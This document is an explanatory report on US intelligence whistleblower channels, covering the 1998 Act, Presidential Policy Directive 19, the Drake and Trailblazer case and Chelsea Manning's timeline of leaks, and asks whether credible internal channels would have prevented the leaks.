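# Why Manning and Snowden leaked instead of reporting internally, and whether protected channels prevent such leaks

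## Reporting channels for people with security clearances before 2010

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an intelligence analyst in the US Army, passed hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic records to the website WikiLeaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts electronic communications, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. Both said they acted out of conscience. Both also had official channels for raising objections, and critics have asked why they did not rely on them. It is harder to say whether they would have reported internally if a safe and effective channel had existed. Their own accounts of what they did help answer this, as do the channels themselves and what happened to people who had used them in earlier years.

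*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019), a Congressional Research Service report, defines whistleblowing as a lawful disclosure of apparent wrongdoing "to an authorized recipient". Such recipients can include a supervisor, an inspector general or an intelligence committee of Congress, and the official routes to them are called internal channels. A newspaper is not an authorized recipient, however grave the wrongdoing, so giving it classified material is leaking, which whistleblower law does not protect. Spying means passing secrets to a foreign power. Most people would distinguish sharply between a paid agent and someone who leaks material because they believe it shows wrongdoing, but prosecutors have used the Espionage Act of 1917 against both. The Brennan Center noted in *National Security Whistleblowing* (2013) that the judges in the cases of Manning and the former CIA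 officer John Kiriakou held that the defendant's subjective intent was irrelevant. Whistleblower status is also no defence to a criminal charge, since it protects an employee only from dismissal and similar measures.

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. Most intelligence jobs require one, and federal law makes it a condition of employment at the NSA, so an agency that withdraws someone's clearance in practice ends their career there. An inspector general is an official inside an agency who investigates complaints and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. A contractor employee does government work while employed by a private company, as Snowden was by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Contractor employees may have different rights from civil servants who hold the same clearance and work with the same files.

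### What the statutes offered

Soldiers were the first to get a whistleblower law, the Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988, now section 1034 of title 10 of the US Code. It bars the armed forces from using personnel actions to retaliate against service members for protected communications, chiefly those to a member of Congress or an inspector general. The act applied to someone in Manning's position, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that it included no procedure for safely communicating classified evidence.

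Civil servants had stronger protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Agencies may not fire, demote or cut the pay of employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a specific danger to the public. Employees may give classified evidence only to certain officials, including their agency's inspector general. An employee punished for reporting can bring a claim before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a quasi-judicial body outside the agency. The board can restore the employee's position and award back pay and damages, and an employee who loses can appeal to a federal court.

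Congress excluded the intelligence agencies from these protections. *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections* (Perry, 2014) lists the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA among the agencies excluded. So the staff most likely to come across secret wrongdoing had no board to go to if their employer punished them for reporting it.

Nine years later Congress passed the *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998*. In its findings it conceded that employees and contractors feared reprisal, and that this fear "may have impaired the flow of information" to the intelligence committees. Its answer was a procedure. For someone working at the NSA, the steps as enacted were these:

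1. The employee takes the complaint to the Inspector General of the Department of Defense. (CIA staff go to the CIA's own inspector general and FBI staff to the Justice Department's.) A deputy who receives it has seven days to pass it up.
2. Within 14 calendar days the inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible and, if it does, sends it to the head of the department or agency.
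3. The head has seven calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general does not send it on, or sends it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. Before doing so the employee must give the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact Congress, and must then obtain and follow the head's directions on secure contact.
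5. The inspector general must tell the employee of each action taken on the complaint within three days. No court may review what the inspector general or the agency head did.

The fourth step is weak because the head of the agency, who may be responsible for the programme at issue, learns in advance who intends to approach Congress and about what. The employee must also wait for directions before proceeding, and the Act sets no deadline for giving them.

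Only an "urgent concern" qualifies for this procedure. The term covers a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information, and also lying to Congress or wilfully withholding material facts from it. It does not cover "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", so an analyst who believes that a programme is lawful but wrong has no urgent concern to report. This exclusion may matter much more for a complaint about secret surveillance than for one about stolen funds, because an inspector general could treat an objection to a programme that Congress or a court has authorised as a difference of opinion. D'Isidoro (2014) raised this possibility in *Protecting Whistleblowers and Secrets in the Intelligence Community*.

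From the start, the 1998 Act opened its reporting procedure to employees of each agency "or of a contractor", but it gave neither group protection for using it. Perry found that the Act neither explicitly banned retaliation nor provided a mechanism for remedying it. An employee whose agency punished them for reporting could report the punishment as a further urgent concern, through the same procedure and to the same inspector general. The Act refers to section 7(c) of the Inspector General Act of 1978, which already prohibited reprisal against employees who complained to an inspector general, but an NSA employee had no board or court in which to enforce that ban. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, on its page *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, nonetheless describes staff as having a right under the 1998 Act "to be free from retaliatory actions". General language against reprisal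 followed in 2010, and specific protection came only in 2012, with Presidential Policy Directive 19.

Even if everyone kept to the deadlines, Congress might wait 21 days. D'Isidoro illustrates why such a delay matters with the case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who did not work in intelligence. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration briefed its marshals about a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled all their overnight missions until 9 August. MacLean complained to his supervisor and to an inspector general, and was told nothing could be done. He then went to the press. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the cancellations within hours. It later fired him. MacLean could challenge his dismissal under the 1989 Act, which an NSA employee could not have done, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour.

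### Five tests of a credible channel

A procedure can exist in law and still be one that a sensible person would avoid. The chapters that follow call a channel credible if it passes five tests:

- It covers the person, whether soldier, civil servant or contractor employee.
- It covers the objection that the person actually has.
- Its recipient can act independently of the people whose conduct is in question.
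- Someone outside the employer can remedy reprisal.
- The reporter learns the outcome.

These tests were devised for this report, and no statute or oversight body uses them in this form. Another author might reasonably add speed or anonymity. The tests don't measure whether a complaint succeeds, because a channel can work properly and still reject a bad complaint.

### The complaint about Trailblazer

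In September 2002, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, who had recently retired from the NSA, and Diane Roark, a senior staff member of the House intelligence committee, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about Trailblazer. This was a large programme to buy a new system for collecting intelligence from the world's digital networks. The NSA had preferred it to ThinThread, a smaller system developed inside the agency. Snowden later cited the case, which began as a dispute over money, as a warning of what happens to people who try official channels.

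Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, shared their view. According to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016), he had already taken his concerns to senior NSA officials and to members and staff of Congress. He joined the complaint but asked the inspector general's office to keep his role anonymous because he still worked at the agency.

*Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit, summarised the complaint as one of fraud, waste and abuse. The unredacted allegations are that Trailblazer wasted money, and that the NSA disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs and modified or suppressed studies. The auditors' description is a better guide than the Washington Examiner's later account in *Claim*, which described the complaint as a concern that Trailblazer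 was an illegal telephone surveillance programme. Drake did also object to surveillance that he thought unconstitutional, but the audit examined how the agency was buying a computer system.

The auditors largely agreed with the complainants on that question. They worked from April 2003 to May 2004 and delivered their report on 15 December 2004. The Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste* quotes their conclusions that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" and might be developing "a less capable long-term digital network exploitation solution" that would take longer and cost much more. NSA managers objected to the statement about suppressed studies, and the auditors replied that they had documents to support it. The blog emptywheel reproduced this exchange in *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread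 and Trailblazer*. Patrick Eddington, who read the classified report in 2013 as an aide to Representative Rush Holt, judged that it "completely validated" the core allegations. He is a committed critic of the NSA, but the published passages also support those allegations.

Many of the people interviewed for the audit, including NSA staff and contractor personnel, asked for anonymity "for fear of management reprisal", even though they were answering questions from an inspector general, one of the most official channels available.

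NSA managers rejected two of the six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Drake complained to The Washington Times (2011) that the agency "never even accepted the basis" for the investigation. The NSA dropped Trailblazer in 2006, after spending $1.2 billion on it, according to D'Isidoro.

### From source to defendant

By that time Drake had given information to a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*, which from January 2006 published a series of articles on mismanagement at the NSA, including mismanagement of Trailblazer. Drake maintained that he had disclosed nothing classified. But according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's later *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, Drake told the FBI that he had given the reporter unclassified and "for official use only" material, and acknowledged that some classified information might have been included.

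In July 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark. On 28 November they searched Drake's. The NSA suspended his access to classified information that day and took his badge the next, which also ended his teaching post at the National Defense University. In April 2008 it notified him that it was revoking his clearance and proposed to dismiss him for lacking one. He resigned two days later.

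Accounts differ on what first drew investigators to Drake. According to the inspector general, the NSA's security staff identified him while looking into the *Sun* articles. D'Isidoro and the Project On Government Oversight trace the case to the search for the source of *The New York Times*'s December 2005 story on warrantless wiretapping. Drake was not that source. The difference matters because, if investigators began with the wiretapping leak, they needed some reason to look at the people who had complained about Trailblazer.

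The indictment of 14 April 2010 charged Drake with ten counts: five of wilfully retaining national defence information, under the Espionage Act, one of obstructing justice and four of making false statements. He faced up to 35 years in prison. No count charged him with giving secrets to the reporter. According to the Project On Government Oversight, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents associated with his cooperation with the audit. That was probably the most alarming fact in the case for anyone at the NSA who was thinking of saving evidence for an inspector general.

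Shortly before trial, on 9 June 2011, Drake agreed to plead guilty to one misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer, and the Justice Department dropped all ten felony counts. The judge, who called the government's conduct "unconscionable", sentenced him to probation and community service. *A Whistleblowing Precedent* (Government Executive, 2011) reported that a heavily redacted version of the inspector general's audit became public in June 2011 after a freedom of information request.

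Drake used official channels, saw no result, and then talked to a newspaper, so the NSA could say that it acted because he had talked to the newspaper. His case therefore does not clearly show that the government punished him for using official channels. The other four complainants are stronger evidence, because they had the complaint in common with Drake but prosecutors never charged any of them with leaking.

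### John Crane's allegation

In May 2016 John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, offered an explanation for the searches. He had been responsible for the Pentagon's whistleblower programme until he lost his job early in 2013. Crane told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, whose book *Bravehearts* made the story public, that colleagues had "revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department". He also accused them of withholding and perhaps destroying evidence after the indictment, and of lying about it to a federal judge.

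The first charge, if true, is the worst of the three. Under the Inspector General Act, an inspector general needs an employee's consent to disclose that they made a complaint, unless disclosure is "unavoidable during the course of the investigation". If the office gave a confidential source's name to prosecutors looking for a leaker, the prosecutors could have used that person's complaint as a lead.

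Crane accused Lynne Halbrooks, the former acting inspector general, and Henry Shelley, the office's general counsel. Halbrooks called the allegations false in a statement to Government Executive for *Fired Pentagon Whistleblower Goes Public in Attack on IG’s Office* (2016). The inspector general's office itself asked the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate. In March 2016 the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblower cases, had already found a "substantial likelihood" that Crane was right and referred the matter for inquiry. Such a finding triggers an investigation but does not determine guilt, so Hertsgaard overstated it when he told Democracy Now!, in *Pentagon Whistleblower’s Disclosures Put a Lie to Obama, Clinton Claims About Snowden*, that it was the highest threshold of proof the agency could have asserted.

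Special Counsel Henry Kerner closed the case on 10 September 2018 without vindicating Crane, as Government Executive reported in *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018). The Justice Department's inspector general had found no evidence that the Pentagon office improperly destroyed documents related to the audit. Reviewers had some concern about how the office preserved sensitive records, but Kerner thought the findings reasonable. Shelley said that he was "ultimately vindicated". Crane replied that the inquiry had shielded misconduct by inspectors general.

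Kerner resolved charges about documents and false statements about them, but his reported findings did not settle whether anyone gave Drake's name to the Justice Department. Crane says someone did. He was well placed to know, but he is in a bitter dispute with the people he accuses. Eddington offers some support for Crane's claim. After talking to the complainants, he concluded that someone in the inspector general's office had falsely accused one or more of them of leaking. Drake's own testimony weakens the claim. He told investigators that he had openly visited the auditors' temporary office, inside NSA headquarters, about a dozen times in 18 months, and that he believed the agency knew. The NSA may therefore have known of his role well before anyone could have betrayed it, though that would not explain why the FBI also went to the homes of the other four complainants.

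### How the channel scores

The 1998 Act covered Drake because he was an NSA employee. It did not cover the others who complained with him, because it applied to employees of the intelligence agencies and their contractors. Binney, Wiebe and Loomis had retired, and Roark worked for Congress. The Pentagon's hotline still accepted their complaint. But laws that protect people's jobs do little for those who have already left, and they don't protect anyone from a search warrant.

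The channel covered Drake's complaints about waste and mismanagement, and the auditors took them seriously. His belief that the NSA was breaking the law and violating the Constitution would also have met the definition of an urgent concern on its face, but the audit was confined to procurement. The case is therefore weak evidence about how the channel would have handled the kind of complaint Snowden later had.

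The record is most mixed on independence. The inspector general's staff investigated a powerful agency, stood by their conclusions when its managers objected, and protected the anonymity of the people they interviewed. But they could only make recommendations, and the NSA was free to disagree. Figures that Crane gave Democracy Now! suggest a more general reluctance to confront senior people. Over two and a half years, he said, the Pentagon office received 482 allegations against senior Army officials, accepted ten and substantiated one, whereas the Army's own investigators examined 372 and substantiated 102. The two bodies may have received different kinds of complaints, but the gap is very wide. Jesselyn Radack, who represented Drake, writes in *Challenges in Defending National Security Whistleblowers* that the offices meant to protect whistleblowers are often used to retaliate against them.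 This one case can't show that it happens often. The audit seems to deserve a partial pass, but there is a serious question about how the office handled names.

The channel failed to address reprisal. Drake's lawyers filed a complaint in December 2010, and only the same inspector general could hear it. The office declined to investigate while he was under indictment, when he most needed help, and began only in March 2012. In its *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, it accepted that Drake had made numerous protected disclosures and had given the auditors valuable help. But it cleared the NSA, finding that the officials who suspended his clearance and placed him on leave had acted on what the FBI told them and had not known about his part in the audit.

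That may well be accurate, but it answers a narrow question. If the complaint first brought Drake to the FBI's attention, the last officials to act could have done so without knowing how the case began. The investigators did not examine that possibility. They also did not examine Drake's claim that the NSA steadily took away his duties in 2004, when the audit ended, and in 2005, because they considered those years too long ago to be practical. No article had yet appeared in the *Sun*, so these events were the hardest to explain as a result of his talking to a newspaper. Drake told Common Dreams (2015) that the result was a "shoddy seven-page" report on five months of a decade-long ordeal. He had nowhere else to take the matter because, according to the inspector general's report, neither the courts nor the Merit Systems Protection Board could review a security clearance decision as a personnel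 action.

The channel met the fifth test, learning the outcome, only in form. The 1998 Act requires notice within three days of each action in forwarding a complaint to Congress, but it sets no deadline for investigating the complaint and gives the complainant no right to see the findings. In this case, the audit report took more than two years to arrive and was classified Top Secret, and a public version followed six and a half years later. Drake and his colleagues could see that the NSA continued Trailblazer after the audit and dropped it after the newspaper articles. That sequence does not prove that the articles caused the NSA to drop the program, but a colleague with a complaint would have had little else by which to judge the channel.

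## What Manning reported, and when, in 2010

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act covered Chelsea Manning, as a soldier, if she went to an inspector general or Congress, a protection Thomas Drake lacked. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, complained on ABC's *Nightline* that she "didn't go through any of the whistleblowing channels at the time", as Common Dreams (2017) reported. By her own account, she did not go to an inspector general or Congress. She did take one objection to officers in her brigade, who told her to drop it, and she later described the episode as a turning point. She had already given WikiLeaks her largest collection of documents before that episode, so the officers' response did not prompt that leak.

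The best evidence for the order of events is a statement that Manning wrote in detention and read to a military court on 28 February 2013, when she pleaded guilty to ten of 22 counts. (Records from that time call Manning Bradley; she came out as a woman that August.) The journalist Alexa O'Brien transcribed the statement in the courtroom (*Transcript*, 2013). Manning gave it three years after the events, to the judge who would later sentence her, so her account of her motives needs some caution. Her dates are more reliable, since lawyers for both sides agreed that they fell within the wider ranges the prosecution had charged.

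### From the war logs to the cables

Manning arrived in Iraq in October 2009 as an intelligence analyst with an Army brigade responsible for eastern Baghdad. She worked every day with short reports in which units recorded attacks, bombings and casualties. The collected reports from Iraq and Afghanistan became known as the war logs. She kept copies as backups for her job, and said she had no other use for them in mind at first. In late November she began reading about WikiLeaks, and by January she was following its public chat room.

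On 8 January 2010 Manning took the war logs out of the secure facility where she worked. In her statement, she said she had planned to carry them home on leave and decide there what to do. She was less tentative when questioned on the day she gave the statement, saying that before leaving Iraq she "knew I was going to probably give it to some news organization", according to O'Brien's fuller *Transcript* of the hearing.

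Manning's leave began on 23 January. Near Boston, she asked her boyfriend what he would do if he had documents that the public ought to see. He seemed confused, and she dropped the subject. She then telephoned *The Washington Post*, her first choice, from her aunt's house in Maryland and talked for about five minutes to a woman who said she was a reporter. The woman said the paper might be interested, but senior editors would have to see the material first. Manning did not think the woman was taking the call seriously. Manning also left a message on an answering machine at *The New York Times* and never heard back. She thought of walking into Politico's offices, but a blizzard made travel difficult. On 3 February she uploaded the war logs to WikiLeaks.

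Manning has since put more of the blame on technology. In a 2017 interview described on WNYC's *Chelsea Manning on Life After Prison*, she said that the newspapers had struggled to provide the security she insisted on. She made a similar point in 2018, in Democracy Now!'s *Chelsea Manning's Platform for U.S. Senate*, adding that she had only about 12 days and lost three to snow. Her court statement describes no discussion of security with either paper, and one short call and one recorded message gave them little chance to refuse the security she wanted.

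She returned to Iraq on 11 February. Four days later she sent WikiLeaks a cable from the US embassy in Reykjavik about Iceland's dispute with Britain and the Netherlands over a bank collapse. She thought the two larger countries were bullying Iceland and the United States would not help because it had nothing to gain. By her account, WikiLeaks published the cable within hours.

That quick result changed her plans for a video her colleagues had been discussing, which showed an American helicopter crew killing two Reuters employees and other people in Baghdad in July 2007. She had meant to give it to the Reuters office in London after her deployment, but instead sent it to WikiLeaks around 21 February.

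Manning complained only after this. On 27 February a battalion reported that Iraq's Federal Police had detained 15 people for printing "anti-Iraqi literature". On 2 March an operations officer told her to find out who they were and how much the arrests mattered. She found that none of them had known ties to militias or terrorism. An interpreter read the publication and called it benign. It was a scholarly critique of corruption in the cabinet of the prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki. Manning reported this to the officer in charge of the operations centre. He and a captain who overheard told her to "drop it" and to help the police find more of these print shops. She then complained to the other analysts and to her section's senior sergeant. Some sympathised, but nobody wanted to act.

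By 5 March she had sent the file to WikiLeaks. She hoped for press coverage before Iraq's election on 7 March, because she believed the police would probably torture any other critics of Maliki she helped them find. Her contact at WikiLeaks wanted more evidence, and the site never published the file. None of the offences she admitted involved it.

On 8 March Manning sent WikiLeaks the military's assessments of detainees at Guantanamo Bay and an Army counterintelligence report on WikiLeaks itself. On 22 March she sent two intelligence documents whose contents had upset her. About 10 April she sent the State Department cables and, around the same time, an investigation into an American airstrike in Afghanistan that, according to press reports, had killed 100 to 150 civilians. She lost her access to the secure facility on 8 May after an altercation, and the Army arrested her later that month.

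### What the rebuff can explain

Manning sent the war logs four weeks before anyone told her to drop a complaint. The logs were probably also the largest part of what she leaked, since *Chelsea Manning explains why she leaked secret military documents* (Effron and Shubailat, 2017) puts the total at over 700,000 documents, and Manning put the cables at about 260,000. She also sent the Reykjavik cable and the helicopter video before she made the complaint.

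The rebuff does explain why she leaked the detainee file, since it contained the same evidence her superiors had refused to consider. It may also partly explain why she leaked the Guantanamo assessments. Manning told the judge that the arrests had started her thinking about detention in general, and that this was one reason she went back to records she had first come across in 2009. The link to the cables is weaker. She said she read more of them in late March because her online conversations with WikiLeaks had tailed off and she had nothing but work to distract her.

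Manning gave the episode much more weight soon afterwards, when she confided in Adrian Lamo, a former hacker who reported her to the authorities. Wired's *'I Can't Believe What I'm Confessing to You'* (2010) published about a quarter of their online chats from late May. In them, she told Lamo that the arrests had "made me rethink the world more than anything". She said that she had run to the officer with her discovery, that he had told her to shut up, and that "everything started slipping after that".

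This need not contradict the dates. Manning told Lamo that she had always questioned how things worked, but that this time she was part of something she was completely against. With the war logs, she had mostly been reading about other people's actions, but now she had orders to help find people for the police to arrest. The episode may well have been the worst moment of her deployment without being the reason she began to leak. She was also imprecise about dates in the chats. She told Lamo that she had watched the helicopter video in 2009 and kept it in mind for perhaps six weeks before sending it. In court she said that she first saw it in mid-February 2010 and sent it about a week later. On either account, she sent it before the complaint.

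In 2014 she told the story again in an opinion article for *The New York Times*, which Common Dreams (2014) reprinted. She used it to show how little Americans knew about repression around the Iraqi election. She wrote that it was "not the first (or the last) time" she had felt compelled to question the mission, but did not claim that the incident had led her to WikiLeaks.

Her 2022 memoir, *README.txt*, opens in a bookshop in Rockville, Maryland, according to the excerpt published by Macmillan. She told the court that she had uploaded the war logs in the same town. The chapter is dated 8 February 2010, five days after the date in her court statement but still more than three weeks before the complaint. In an interview about the book with Good Morning America, she stood by its claim that nobody can work in intelligence without imagining disclosure. She said her colleagues had thought about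 it too, and had probably held back for the same reason she had hesitated, which was that their careers had become part of who they were. This suggests that she had considered leaking in general terms before any particular complaint failed. The memoir is less useful on which documents moved her and why. *The Parts of Chelsea Manning's Book Censored by the US Government* (Gosztola, 2022) reports that official reviewers stopped her from describing what she had leaked.

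### What each disclosure objected to

The table lists the reasons Manning gave in court for her five main disclosures. The last column applies section 1034, the military whistleblower law, which protects lawful reports on any subject. For the law to protect her, she would have had to share classified evidence only with people cleared to see it.

| Disclosure | Her stated reason | Breach of law or objection to policy? | Would section 1034 have protected a report to an inspector general or Congress? |
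|---|---|---|---|
| War logs, 3 February | To start a public debate about the wars and about counterinsurgency | Policy | Yes, but she alleged no specific violation to investigate |
| Helicopter video, about 21 February | Alarm at the crew's conduct; Reuters and the public should see it | Possible breach of the rules of engagement | Yes |
| Detainee file, by 5 March | To stop the arrest and likely torture of Maliki's critics | Possible breach, through US help to the police | Yes; this is the clearest case |
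| Guantanamo assessments, 8 March | The US was indefinitely holding people it believed to be innocent or unimportant | Mainly policy, with a legal question about detention | Yes, though the policy was already in public dispute |
| Diplomatic cables, about 10 April | Diplomacy should be more open; the cables showed backdoor deals and "seemingly criminal activity" | Mainly policy | Yes, but she identified no particular crime |

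The answers in the last column hardly differ, so a lack of legal protection does not explain why she reported one of these matters and not the others. The matters differ more in what the recipient of a report could have done. An inspector general can investigate a shooting or an order to assist an abusive police force. But neither an inspector general nor a congressional committee could have given her the national debate she wanted from the war logs while the logs stayed secret. She told the judge that her concern was less the policies than "the lack of openness about the policies". Even a channel that passed all five tests of credibility would probably not have addressed that concern.

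The video is a harder case. Analysts and officers in Manning's section had argued about whether the crew broke the rules of engagement when it fired on a van whose occupants had stopped to help a wounded man. Manning stayed out of the argument and looked for news reports. She learned that Reuters had requested the video under the Freedom of Information Act. The military had replied that it could not say when it would consider the request and that the video might no longer exist, but she was looking at a copy on her unit's shared drive. She assumed the video was secret, but a later review found that it was not classified, and the prosecution confirmed this in court. If the military had handled the Reuters request properly, she would have had much less reason to leak the video.

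A better internal channel might have made the most difference to the detainee file. The officers who rejected Manning's findings also wanted to help the Federal Police, so her chain of command was not independent. She learned the outcome at once and described no punishment for speaking up. An inspector general outside the brigade could have reviewed the order independently, but the election was five days away. Even the procedure that Congress had created for intelligence staff in 1998 allowed three weeks for a complaint to reach its committees. By then Manning also knew from experience that WikiLeaks could publish a document within hours.

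### Conscience, isolation and the prosecution's case

At the trial in the summer of 2013, prosecutors called Manning a traitor, not a whistleblower. One of their charges, if proven, would have undermined her account of a growing unease about the war. They alleged that she had obtained and passed on a video of the Afghan airstrike between 1 November 2009 and 8 January 2010, which could have put her first leak within weeks of her arrival in Iraq. Manning pleaded not guilty to that charge, and the judge acquitted her of it. The judge also acquitted her of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge, but convicted her under the Espionage Act.

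At the plea hearing in February, the prosecutors asked the narrower question of whether passages where Manning sounded proud of what she had done, such as her hope that the Reykjavik cable might "right a wrong", were consistent with her admission that she had discredited the Army. The judge, Colonel Denise Lind, allowed that Manning might have had a "personal noble motive". Lind called what Manning had done "self-help", meaning that a soldier acts against a rule she disagrees with. Manning accepted the description and agreed that the Army could not function if junior soldiers overrode decisions this way.

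The chats with Lamo offer some evidence that Manning was not motivated by money. She said that someone more malicious could have sold the material to Russia or China. When Lamo asked why she had not, she replied that it belonged in the public domain and that another state would only use it to gain an edge. She said this in private and had no obvious need to impress Lamo with her patriotism. Her answer does not prove that conscience was her only motive, but it fits what she did with the documents.

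The same chats show that Manning was in serious distress. She told Lamo that she had long been isolated, felt helpless, and was ignored unless she had something people needed. In passages published in Boing Boing's *Wikileaks* (2010), she wrote that she had "totally lost" her mind and had only wanted time to work out who she was. In court she said that she had no close friends in her section and that her roommate was uncomfortable with what he took to be her sexuality. She came to look forward to talking almost daily with her contact at WikiLeaks, though she later realized that the friendship had mattered more to her than to the other person.

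Her superiors had reason to notice her distress. O'Brien's *Investigations* includes evidence from the Army's inquiry into Manning's unit that one colleague was ready to testify that the section's senior sergeant had decided to do nothing about her problems. He was apparently the same sergeant who heard her complaint about the detainees. Unnamed military officials told *The Washington Post* that a mental health specialist had advised against sending her to Iraq, and that supervision of her there had been grossly negligent. A soldier who has seen a supervisor ignore obvious distress may reasonably doubt that he will act on a complaint about the police, though Manning did not make that connection in her statement.

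Distress is a weaker explanation for the first leak than for what followed. Manning's most desperate messages date from May, when she had lost her analyst's job and was waiting for the Army to discharge her. Her friendship with the WikiLeaks contact grew after she submitted the video, so it may help explain why she went on leaking, but not why she began. She said that nobody at WikiLeaks pressed her for more. Her lawyer told the judge that a medical board had found no serious mental disease or defect, and Manning said that her mind had been clear and her only unusual symptom was trouble sleeping. A guilty plea depended on answers like these, but after her release she still rejected the idea that the leaks were a troubled young person's cry for help, in an interview with Brockes (2022), *Chelsea Manning*.

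### The alternatives she named in court

Colonel Lind also asked about the defence of necessity, which excuses a crime if a person had no other way to prevent serious and imminent harm. Manning said it did not apply because "I had a lot of alternatives". When Lind asked her to describe them, she said she could have asked her chain of command for guidance on releasing information, or gone to the public affairs office, which had authority to release it. She also mentioned the Freedom of Information Act and unspecified "other avenues". Later in the hearing she said that she "didn't even look at the possible channels" for releasing the Guantanamo assessments properly.

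The three alternatives she named were all ways of making information public. In this answer she did not mention an inspector general or Congress, the recipients whistleblower law designated for a soldier's reports. She seems to have been thinking about how to publish information rather than how to report misconduct. One of the three was less promising than she made it sound, since she knew how the military had treated the Reuters request.

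Manning's answers are not fully reliable, because the judge could not have accepted the plea if she had insisted that she had no choice. The same is true of her apology on 14 August 2013, when she was asking for a lighter sentence. O'Brien's *Transcript* (2013) of that day's hearing records her saying, "In retrospect I should have worked more aggressively inside the system". The court sentenced her to 35 years in prison.

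President Obama commuted Manning's sentence in January 2017, and after her release she took a very different view. Effron and Shubailat reported that when ABC asked why she had not gone up the chain of command, she answered that "the channels are there, but they don't work". On Democracy Now! the following year, she said there were "no safe channels". She mentioned people the lawyer Jesselyn Radack had defended after they used the proper routes, and said the government's Insider Threat Program automatically put anyone who raised a concern under surveillance.

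These are poor evidence of what Manning was thinking in early 2010, though they may be good reasons for someone to distrust the channels today. The government created the Insider Threat Program partly in response to her leaks. Prosecutors indicted Drake, Radack's best-known client, on 14 April 2010, a few days after Manning sent the cables. In her court statement, Manning never gave fear of reprisal as a reason for going to WikiLeaks.

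## Presidential Policy Directive 19 and the contractors it left out

As a soldier, Manning was covered by a statute that forbade reprisal. Civilian intelligence staff still had no equivalent in 2012, when the Senate voted unanimously to give them one. The provision was part of the bill that became the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act, which strengthened the 1989 law for most other federal employees. The Project on Government Oversight's *Does New Policy Protect Intelligence Whistleblowers?* reports that Congress removed the provision to overcome objections from Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee. It was the second time lawmakers had dropped intelligence workers from such legislation, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *New protections coming for disgruntled intelligence workers*. The agencies had long argued that people with access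 to the most sensitive secrets needed different treatment and already had adequate ways to seek redress.

President Obama then signed Presidential Policy Directive 19 on 10 October 2012, ordering some of the whistleblower protections that Congress had declined to enact. The press reported it the next day, but the administration did not publish the text for several months. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, called the directive a significant breakthrough. But he warned that until agencies wrote their own rules, whistleblowers would have no due process to enforce their new rights. Most agencies had until July 2013 to write those rules, and the first newspaper story based on Snowden's documents appeared that June.

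### The text of the directive

The directive, the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), has three main parts. Part A forbids officials to take, recommend or threaten a "personnel action" against an intelligence agency employee because of a protected disclosure. Personnel actions include dismissal, demotion, transfer, a poor performance evaluation and an order to undergo psychiatric testing. An employee who alleges reprisal can ask the agency's inspector general to review the case. The inspector general may recommend reinstatement, back pay, legal costs or damages, and the head of the agency must "carefully consider" the recommendation but need not follow it. Part A excludes the FBI, which had separate rules, and members of the armed forces, whom section 1034 covered.

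Part B applies the same ban and the same kind of review to security clearances, and it binds every executive agency that holds classified information. This was probably the more important change, because the 1998 Act did not mention clearances and Drake had no outside body to turn to when the NSA acted against his clearance.

Part C lets an employee who has exhausted the agency's own review appeal to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who works across all the agencies. The Inspector General may convene a panel of three inspectors general to hear the appeal, but may also refuse. If there is a panel, the Inspector General chairs it and chooses the other two members from a list of seven departments and agencies, excluding whichever one conducted the original review. The panel has 180 days to reach a conclusion. It too can only recommend a remedy, and the agency head then has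 90 days to report what action they have taken. If no report arrives, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the president.

The directive protects a report only if it goes to someone on a short list:

- a supervisor in the employee's direct chain of command, up to the head of the agency
- the inspector general of the agency or of its parent department
- the Director of National Intelligence or the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community
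- a person whom one of these officials has designated to receive reports
- Congress, but only through the procedure in the 1998 Act.

The directive protects an employee only if they reasonably believe that the information shows abuse of authority, gross waste, gross mismanagement, a breach of a law, rule or regulation, or a danger to public health or safety that is both substantial and specific. Someone who thinks a lawful programme is wrong would have to present it as an abuse of authority. The directive would not protect an employee who went straight to a member of an intelligence committee.

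The ban on reprisals applied from the day Obama signed the directive, but agencies had 270 days, until 7 July 2013, to certify that they had a review process. That process would cover only reprisals that took place after certification. The Director of National Intelligence had a year to issue policies making staff aware of their protection. In the spring of 2013, an agency could therefore comply with the timetable without offering its staff any review or telling them about the directive.

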